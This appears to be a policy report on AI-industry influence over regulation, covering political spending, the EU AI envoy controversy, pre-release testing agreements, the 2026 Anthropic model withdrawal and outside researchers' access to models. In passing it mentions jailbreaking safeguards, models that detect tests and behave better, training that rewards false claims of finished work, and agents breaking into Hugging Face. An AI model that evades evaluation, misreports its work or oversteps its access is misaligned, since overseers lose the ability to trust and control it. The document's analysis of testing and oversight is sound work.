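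Most of the AI networks' early spending went to primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records for The Intercept, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI. Bores lost in June. His loss may frighten other legislators who are considering similar bills, but it doesn't prove that the money decided the race, since both networks spent heavily and voters had other things to consider.

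The networks then became much more cautious. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, by Sledge's count, and campaign-finance observers thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Unspent money can still influence legislators, because those who expect a difficult primary in two years know it is there.

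Some of the campaigning is hard for outsiders to trace. Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future, runs advertisements for federal rather than state regulation and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). WIRED later reported that it had paid for undisclosed advertising by social media influencers, according to *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release by The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. In a May 2026 complaint to the Federal Election Commission, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that two super PACs in the Leading the Future network had used shell companies to hide what they were buying, according to its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*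 (2026).

The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but AI companies are not all paying for the same policies. *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) describes the spending as a reflection of political divisions within the industry. Anyone alleging regulatory capture therefore has to name the companies that wanted a rule and the ones that lost, rather than attribute the rule to "the industry" as a whole.

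A donation to the side that wants more regulation also doesn't prove that a company is acting in the public interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors face the same costs. Another interviewee thought some companies sincerely prioritized public safety. Anthropic's gifts could fit either explanation, or both.

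### Moving between government and industry

Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was known in office as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A former minister knows how officials think and whom to call, which a start-up could otherwise take years to learn.

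In one American example, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a public policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. Having a second representative is evidence of better access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft changed anyone's mind.

The experts disagreed about how much this movement mattered. Two did not consider it a major problem in early 2024. Others expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would value the people who wrote the rules for knowing how to interpret them. One compared AI with the nuclear industry in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

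Companies can also pay for technical staff to work inside government. Congressional offices often have no money for such posts, and a company may simply want lawmakers to write rules that work. The former congressional staffer thought offices with more technical expertise were at least somewhat less likely to support the most extreme regulation. A critic could call that capture, but the experts may also have noticed real flaws in the bills.

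### The Commission's industrial AI envoy

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, a new advisory post. Snabe had chaired the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens since 2018 (Eunews, 2026). Siemens spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels and had urged the EU to narrow the AI Act, according to The Good Lobby's *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*. Stan (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* that Siemens had helped roll back parts of the Act weeks before the appointment.

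Snabe had other connections with the industry besides Siemens. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) lists seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which provides power generation for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with holdings across the digital industry. In the same press release, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, says that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

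The Commission replied on 4 June that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of C3.ai and Google Cloud, until his term ended in March 2027. It also said there would be safeguards for his possible return to industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). A spokesperson gave no details of the safeguards, citing data protection, Eunews reported. The Commission also said it could not release documents from its assessment of the conflict, according to MLex's *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser*.

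Few critics were satisfied. The appointment was still drawing questions about a conflict of interest on 9 June, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). On 10 June, four campaign groups asked the Commission to cancel it. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes a rule requiring commissioners to ensure that "there is no conflict of interest" between an adviser's duties and any outside activities.

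Three months later the groups had received no reply. On 10 September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to reply, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). In November the Ombudsman published *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), a case page on whether the appointment had followed the rules. The page describes a complaint and is not a ruling against the Commission. Snabe was still the envoy on 30 November, when Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported his warning about the AI race.

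The campaigners have a reasonable case about the conflict of interest. An adviser who suspends a board seat stops taking part in that company's decisions, but can keep any shares and go back when the term ends. The rule they quote is preventive, so they only need to show that the conflict existed when the Commission appointed Snabe, not that he gave bad advice. The unpublished assessment might address their objection, but nobody outside the Commission can check it.

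A claim of regulatory capture would need evidence that Snabe's advice had changed a policy for the worse. Stanciuc (2026), citing Politico, reports in *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI* that in September Snabe told commissioners to concentrate on using AI to raise productivity rather than on chasing American and Chinese models. This would suit Siemens, which sells software to factories, but it is also fairly ordinary advice for a region whose AI developers are behind, and an adviser with no shares might have said the same. The changes to the AI Act that Siemens had lobbied for came before Snabe's appointment, so his work as envoy can't have caused them.

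### Research money and prestige

Many experts worry about industry funding of research even when they don't think anyone is buying results. A company can look for academics who already agree with it and give them grants, advisory posts or a professorship. Officials then hear these academics' views more often, even though the views haven't changed. Academics who study large models also depend on companies for computing power, so they may choose projects useful to the company that supplies it.

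AI companies gain a say in which questions researchers study by funding some of the research. The AI Safety Fund, for example, gives grants to independent researchers for work that includes evaluating the risks of frontier models. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI provide part of the money. Meta has its own grant programme for university staff who develop new tests. Some useful tests might not exist without these grants.

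An AI ethics researcher told Wei about a conversation at FAccT, a leading conference on the social effects of AI. The researcher asked a small group of people, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. The story illustrates how common such ties are, but these people had evidently remained critical. Showing that company money had changed research would require comparing the findings of funded researchers with those of similar researchers who took none. Critics of the industry also have funders. The AI Accountability Lab receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, among others, and one could ask whether that funding affects its choice of topics.

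Prestige affects whose opinion people ask for. The AI Accountability Lab cites a 2024 analysis of the New York Times' reporting on AI in which 67 percent of the quotations came from representatives of commercial technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. The articles tended to present industry representatives as experts and the others as sceptics. Officials who follow AI through such reporting may come to see the companies' view as the informed one.

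Some executives encourage this. An expert at a technical research organisation told Wei that opponents of regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and praise the "builders", who supposedly aren't worried because they know how AI works. Another interviewee said that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". But none of the interviewees thought that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance. Some industry experts deserve their reputation, and an official who distrusted all of them would miss a lot of useful advice.

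### Safety research as a case against legislation

Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can itself become a way to influence policy. They build on a 2003 argument about file-sharing programs by the legal scholar Tim Wu. Wu observed that a company can reduce the burden of a law by avoiding it or by getting it changed, and that software can help a company avoid it. One of Yew and Judge's examples is encryption. If a company can argue that encrypted data is no longer personal data, it may be able to combine and use the data without following privacy law. They then extend the argument to safety testing, which they say can help a company get the law changed.

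Frontier labs have published safety frameworks built on if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The labs present these tests as strong scientific evidence, since the promises would otherwise mean little. But when governments propose binding rules, companies emphasise how young the science is. OpenAI called it "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government. In 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest models, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

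Yew and Judge describe the result as a loop in which governments and companies fund research to improve the tests, the research makes the tests look more authoritative, and the voluntary frameworks that rely on them start to look like an adequate substitute for law. Some of Wei's interviewees had already worried that company frameworks and the White House commitments of 2023 were setting the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge's argument would hold even if every test worked well, and they do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere.

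The first half of the argument has good support, because the companies' own documents contain both claims. The industry's response to SB 1047 is also consistent with it. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* contrasts the 2024 US testing agreements, which followed the industry's lead, with SB 1047, which much of the industry fiercely opposed even though the bill covered only a narrow class of models.

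The second half, that such claims lead governments to choose voluntary standards, is much less certain. The claims may be true. A test can be reliable enough for a lab to act on but too unreliable to write into a statute, because statutes are much harder to revise than company policies. A law passed in 2024 that required a particular test might have required a bad one. Governments also had other reasons to avoid binding rules, including fear of losing business to other countries and, in the Trump administration's case, a general dislike of regulation. Yew and Judge do not show that any government would have passed a stricter law if the companies had said nothing about the state of the science.

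If the science is too immature to test reliably whether a model is dangerous, a government could decide that labs should wait before releasing it, just as it could decide to rely on voluntary standards. Companies favor voluntary standards, which leave them free to continue, but officials don't have to accept that conclusion.

The argument would be more convincing if it were clearer what would count against it. A lab that tests its models and opposes a law fits the argument, but so does a lab that supports a law requiring only the tests it already runs. The best counter-evidence would be labs supporting laws that let officials act on a bad result, for example by stopping a release. Anthropic's funding of the side that wants tighter regulation is some evidence against a simple version of the argument, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the rules Anthropic ends up supporting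 would give officials that power.

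## What do labs and governments gain from pre-release testing agreements?

At least one lab, Anthropic, has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. It took this position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written in June 2026 on the day the US government forced it to withdraw two models. Congress has passed no such law, and American officials instead rely on voluntary testing agreements.

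### How an agreement works

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed the first American agreements, memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that each memorandum covers the institute's access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

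According to NIST, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about nerve agents may still be able to answer it. Officials can test the finished product to learn how well its refusals work, and the less protected version to learn what a criminal would get if those refusals failed.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, a record of known weaknesses and live scores from the company's classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, including the written reasoning of the models that monitor for biological misuse. OpenAI also switched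 off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that the testers could continue.

Testers who can see the classifier's scores will find a way past it sooner than a criminal who can't, and the criminal may never find it. This makes the test results harder to interpret, because the number of flaws found is a poor measure of the danger to the public.

Some testing can take place in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may join. CAISI also gets feedback from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security.

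Testing often goes in rounds. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI says UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

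Testers report the problems they find to the company. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a release. The companies say they act on the findings. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the weaknesses by attacking the released version, when people were already using it.

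Labs can cooperate easily when a fix takes a day, but they would find it much harder to accept a finding that a model shouldn't be released at all. Nothing in the public descriptions of the agreements would prevent a lab from releasing the model anyway, though officials could then try to use another legal power, as they did in June 2026.

### From safety research to national security

The 2024 agreements covered research on safety risks and how to reduce them. A year later, NIST described CAISI's task as helping to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). When CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements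 were now also supposed to keep the government informed about international competition in AI.

NIST didn't publish the new terms with the announcement, so it isn't clear whether the renegotiation left the labs with better or worse terms. NIST said more than 40 evaluations had been completed but didn't list the models or the results.

The public has learned some of the findings from the companies themselves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published blog posts about the testing on the same day. CAISI's three-paragraph announcement referred readers to those posts for the details, as did the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The companies that the government had tested could therefore choose what the public heard about the tests.

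The posts do include some embarrassing material, such as Anthropic's admission that one attack exposed a problem so basic that the company restructured its safeguards. But a company that had left a serious flaw in place would have little reason to write about it, and readers can't tell how often that happens. The good reasons for keeping a working attack secret apply much less to a list of the models tested, the dates, and whether the company fixed what the testers found.

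### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking, a central role in testing models.

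Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Those partners can get the model well before the public does. The order includes confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for the developer's secrets, and it rules out mandatory licensing.

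Trump told officials to design this framework "with AI developers". The relevant section gives no other outside group a part in the design, and mentions researchers only as possible recipients of some of the assessments. This is clear evidence of unequal access, but outsiders can't tell whether it gave the developers influence, because the finished framework is secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, noted in October that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it stopped labs from sharing models with foreign governments. The following month, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials still wouldn't provide details.

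Ten days after the order, the government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards for general use. The government based the ban on export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology out of other countries. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

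Officials feared that hostile users could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness, and that other public models could do what the demonstration showed. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, UK AISI and private testers. None of them had found a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks.

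Both accounts could be honest, since the testers were looking for broad failures and the officials may have thought a narrow one was serious enough. But taking part in pre-release testing did not protect Anthropic from a sudden withdrawal.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two-week standoff working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

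On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did this at the government's request but said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

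### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together let the president decide what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It concedes that no single step created a licence. After what happened to Anthropic, though, companies know what might follow if they refuse a polite request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, also described the order as a preapproval system in practice.

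The legal footing is much weaker than a licensing agency's would be. Just Security, a law and policy publication, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and the order cites none. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, export-control law has to be stretched to cover the withdrawal. A more obvious route would have been an export category for the models themselves, but in May 2025 Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

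A company with a good legal case may still give in, because it would lose customers while waiting for a ruling. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits finish that quickly.

I would call it licensing for the two releases in June, but two cases within a month don't establish a permanent system.

 A proper licence would also have published criteria and a right of appeal, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have had those.

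### What each side gets

Labs get skilled testers who attack their models to help them find weaknesses. Anthropic values the institutes' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how real adversaries behave, much of which a private company can't easily hire. If CAISI finds a weakness and the lab fixes it, criminals can't exploit it later. Labs also get some of this work at public expense, since taxpayers fund CAISI's staff.

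Labs also gain credibility. OpenAI says the collaborations build trust and increase the adoption of AI, and Anthropic cited government testing in defence of Fable on the day it had to withdraw the model. A customer who hears that two governments tested a product may assume they approved it, although neither institute issues approvals.

The benefit of working relationships is harder to measure. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the testers during critical phases, and its engineers probably learned from this what kind of evidence officials find convincing.

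The labs may also get a say in how governments test. OpenAI says that hands-on experience with its systems helps governments develop best practices for the industry. After the June dispute, Anthropic went further and proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and a shared plan for responding to them. Bove reported that Anthropic would develop these with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and that it hoped they would become a basis for industry-wide rules.

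The risk of capture is unusually concrete here because the scale, if officials adopted it, could help determine which flaws justify taking a model off the market. Anthropic had just lost two models for more than two weeks over what it considered a minor flaw, so it has an interest in a scale that rates such flaws as minor, though it may be right that they are. The result can be judged by comparing the companies' first proposal with the version that officials adopt, and by asking whether an independent security researcher would have set the same thresholds.

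Governments mainly learn what a model can do early enough to warn a power company or patch a government network. British experience suggests other benefits. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, producing testing tools that non-profits around the world use, and attracting good technical staff on government pay.

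A tester who has spent a month attacking an unprotected model can contradict the company's account of it. A testing agreement can therefore make officials harder to mislead, even as it brings them closer to the lab. The simplest version of the capture argument omits this effect.

### What the public gets

People who use AI products get safer ones if the companies' accounts are accurate, but they get much less information to check those accounts.

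The best systematic evidence on this concerns the promises that preceded the testing agreements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines the pledges that seven companies made in July 2023, eight more made in September 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company shares information with the government. Two of the researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

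The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, took the top six places and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten.

Companies scored especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The average score is given as 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 percent in its body, but only 17 percent is consistent with the individual companies' scores.

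A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. The largest labs may have scored higher partly because they have larger communications departments. The study also can't show that the pledges changed what companies did, since they might have done many of these things anyway. For instance, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

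Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, both because of their testing agreements. By that standard the agreements improved on the pledges, and Google and Microsoft would probably qualify now too. But the agreements gave information to the government, while the pledges' main weakness was that nobody had arranged for the public to find out whether the companies kept them. Wang and colleagues suggest a modest remedy, a report from each company six months after it makes a commitment. Something similar could work for testing agreements without revealing any attack.

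### Has the industry captured the government, or the reverse?

The American government has not behaved like an agency captured by the labs. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude, its AI model, for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost.

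The appeal ruling is in tension with voluntary testing. A lab must be able to change a model to fix the flaws that CAISI reports, but the Pentagon had treated a similar ability as a danger.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Unlike a CAISI tester, it doesn't need the companies' consent to demand information. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios later reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

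The Pentagon's court fight with Anthropic is good evidence against the idea that the labs control the whole government. It is weaker evidence about any one agency, since CAISI could still be too friendly with Anthropic. The Fable withdrawal is stronger evidence because the order came from the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI. Anthropic's close cooperation with one part of the department didn't stop another part from shutting down the company's best product.

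A government that is hostile to one lab can still favour another. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon the day after the government acted against Anthropic in their contract dispute. OpenAI gained from its rival's trouble, but an accuser would still have to show that OpenAI had worked to cause it.

Testing may also give the government leverage over the labs. In May 2026, before the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that an administration able to hold up a lab's revenue could extract concessions. Suppose a new model would bring in $10 million a day in profit, and customers won't wait for it. A 30-day delay would cost the lab $300 million, so it would be better off accepting almost any demand that cost it less. The government might demand better security, or a chatbot that speaks well of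 the president.

Some of what happened in June fits this reading. OpenAI limited a release it had wanted to make widely, and Anthropic promised earlier access and dedicated staff for the government's priorities once it had its models back. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was punishing a company it disliked. But Anthropic had already been testing its models with the government, so its known concessions were fairly small. Bove, citing Politico, reported that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which suggests that the government's leverage was limited until officials issued a formal order.

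Government leverage doesn't protect the public from capture and may even invite it. An official who can hold up a model for a month has something valuable to trade, and each lab has a reason to seek better treatment than its rivals. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model but approves one from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the framework is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell a safety decision from a favour or a punishment. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration's approach as a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. Outsiders would need such rules to spot unequal treatment.

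### Britain's dependence on consent

UK AISI has a better record than one would expect from its budget or legal authority alone, but it is in a weaker position than CAISI. Most of the models it wants to test belong to American companies, so it needs consent from those companies and, as became clear in 2026, from the American government.

As written, the June export controls applied to all foreign nationals, including British testers. In September, Anthropic kept a newer model, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI until after its release to selected American organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, writes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, and that reports suggested OpenAI would also withhold one. Testers who get a model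 late can still find problems, but they miss the period when the lab can most easily fix them.

The companies may have had little choice. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had since lifted the block. If those reports are right, Britain lost and regained access through decisions made in Washington.

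On 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among the gaps in Britain's defences and discussed a power to stop dangerous ones. But in early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests. He argued that, because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China, a British law could cause the country to lose access to the technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

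Reynolds has a point about bargaining power. A lab that found British tests too slow or intrusive could launch in Britain months late, or not at all, leaving British companies with older models. The lab would lose some sales, but far fewer than if it left the American market.

The events of the autumn support only half of the argument. They show that Britain can lose access to American models, but it lost access for pre-release testing when cooperation was voluntary and it had no mandatory testing law. A law could also apply only to companies that want to sell in Britain, rather than demanding every model before its release anywhere in the world. That would give those companies a reason to comply, though it wouldn't help UK AISI examine a model that its developer was keeping in the United States.

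Reynolds's decision isn't a case of capture just because some labs would no doubt be glad to avoid another set of mandatory tests. A minister who depends on foreign companies for a technology may avoid annoying them without any lobbying, because the risk is obvious. Evidence that labs had threatened to withhold models would strengthen both the charge of capture and Reynolds's warning.

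## What can researchers outside these agreements study?

UK AISI needs consent from the labs, and in practice from Washington, but most scientists who study AI have no agreement with anyone. They study products anyone can buy and open-weight models anyone can download. That is enough for plenty of useful research, such as checking whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or marks an essay lower when the student has a foreign name. But some of the most important questions for safety policy concern unreleased models, rare failures or the conduct of lab staff, and very few outsiders can study those.

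### Six levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to fill this gap by classifying types of access. With black-box access, a tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access gives a partial view of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and company documents. In practice there are about six levels of access.

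| Level of access | A question it helps to answer | Who has it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Will the finished product help an ordinary user do harm? | Everyone |
| Higher usage limits | How often does a rare failure happen? | Labs, government institutes, chosen evaluators, and academics with enough money or credits |
| Fine-tuning | Does safety training hide a dangerous ability? | Labs and some evaluators; customers, within limits, on some models; anyone, on open-weight models |
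| Activations and weights | Has the model noticed that it is in a test? | Labs and very few evaluators; anyone, on open-weight models |
| Training records | Did training reward the bad behaviour? | Labs, and a few evaluators for agreed parts |
| Staff and documents | Does the lab follow its own safety procedures? | Labs and a few embedded evaluators; government institutes see some documents |

Someone who uses the public interface tests the model and its safeguards together, so a refusal may hide knowledge that the model has. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can help reveal that knowledge. If a few hundred examples of cooperative answers are enough to make the model explain how to make a nerve agent, it already had the knowledge, and a thief who stole the model could extract it the same way.

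Activations are the numbers a model computes while it works on a question. They matter because models can sometimes detect a test and behave better during it, and a tester who sees only the answers can't tell such a model from a safe one. Researchers with access to activations can look for internal patterns that tend to go with lying, for example, though these methods make mistakes. Academics do a lot of this work on open-weight models, but their findings may not hold for closed models, whose activations outsiders can't examine.

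In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model would miss too much. They also pointed out that auditors can run many white-box tests through a controlled connection, without the weights leaving the company's servers. Two years later, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described deeper access as highly limited and even basic access as at the developer's discretion.

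Training records can explain where a behaviour came from. If a model claims to have finished work it hasn't done, the records may show that training kept rewarding confident claims of success. Outside researchers who have only the finished model can see the false claim but not these records.

Even full access to a model does not show whether a lab's monitoring covers all the places where staff use it, or what happens after an alarm. To find out, an evaluator needs access to the lab's staff and documents. Apollo Research makes this case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), citing the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Apollo Research, the problem arose long before the final version that outside testers usually receive, so they could not have caught it. Apollo Research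 wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### Why a clean test may mean little

Suppose each query to a model has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer. The chance of 1,000 safe answers in a row is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90.5 percent, so a researcher limited to 1,000 queries has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing the failure even once. That chance rises to 63 percent with 10,000 queries and 95 percent with 30,000. With 100,000 queries, the chance of missing the failure is about 1 in 22,000.

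Finding no dangerous answers in 1,000 queries is only weak evidence that a model doesn't give them at a rate of one in 10,000. A researcher who had thought it 50 percent likely that the model had this flaw should now think it 47.5 percent likely. The result is stronger evidence against more common failures, since 1,000 queries would probably have exposed a failure rate above about one in 330. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a product that answers ten million queries a day would still give 1,000 dangerous answers a day.

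Real failures cluster around certain topics and phrasings rather than occurring at random, so a skilled tester may find one within fifty queries, while an unskilled tester may send 100,000 without finding any. Charnock and colleagues note that this makes black-box results depend heavily on the tester's technique. Finding no failures with a small query budget is therefore weak evidence that none exist, because the tester may have sent too few queries or the wrong ones.

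Grey-box access can reduce the number of queries needed to detect rare dangerous replies. A language model chooses each piece of text from a list of options, each with a probability. A tester who can see the list might learn from a single query that a dangerous reply had a one in 10,000 chance of appearing, instead of querying the model until it appeared. This works best for very short replies, because a model can word a long set of instructions in countless ways.

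Evaluators can be as short of time as they are of queries. The EU's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. In a week, testers can run existing tests but usually can't build a new one or work out why an old one failed. So even evaluators with favoured access sometimes produce null results that deserve little weight.

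### Bans, lawsuits and flaw reports

A researcher who can pay for 100,000 queries may be banned before sending them all. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get harmful output or defeat safeguards, but safety tests often consist of such attempts. An automated monitor can't easily distinguish a chemist testing whether a model will help with a nerve agent from someone who wants to make one. OpenAI lifted its automatic bans for UK AISI, but an academic with an ordinary account has no contact at the company to ask for the same exemption.

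In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect researchers who test systems in good faith under stated rules. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already had legal promises for people who reported ordinary security holes, such as a way to read another customer's data, but these did not reliably cover research on harmful answers from the model itself. Several companies also ran access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because they were small, underfunded and run by the companies themselves.

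The promise about accounts probably matters more day to day, because a company can ban a researcher at almost no cost and end a project overnight, whereas a lawsuit is expensive and embarrassing for the company. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vouch for people. That would largely address the objection, but it wouldn't help an independent researcher whom no institution will vouch for.

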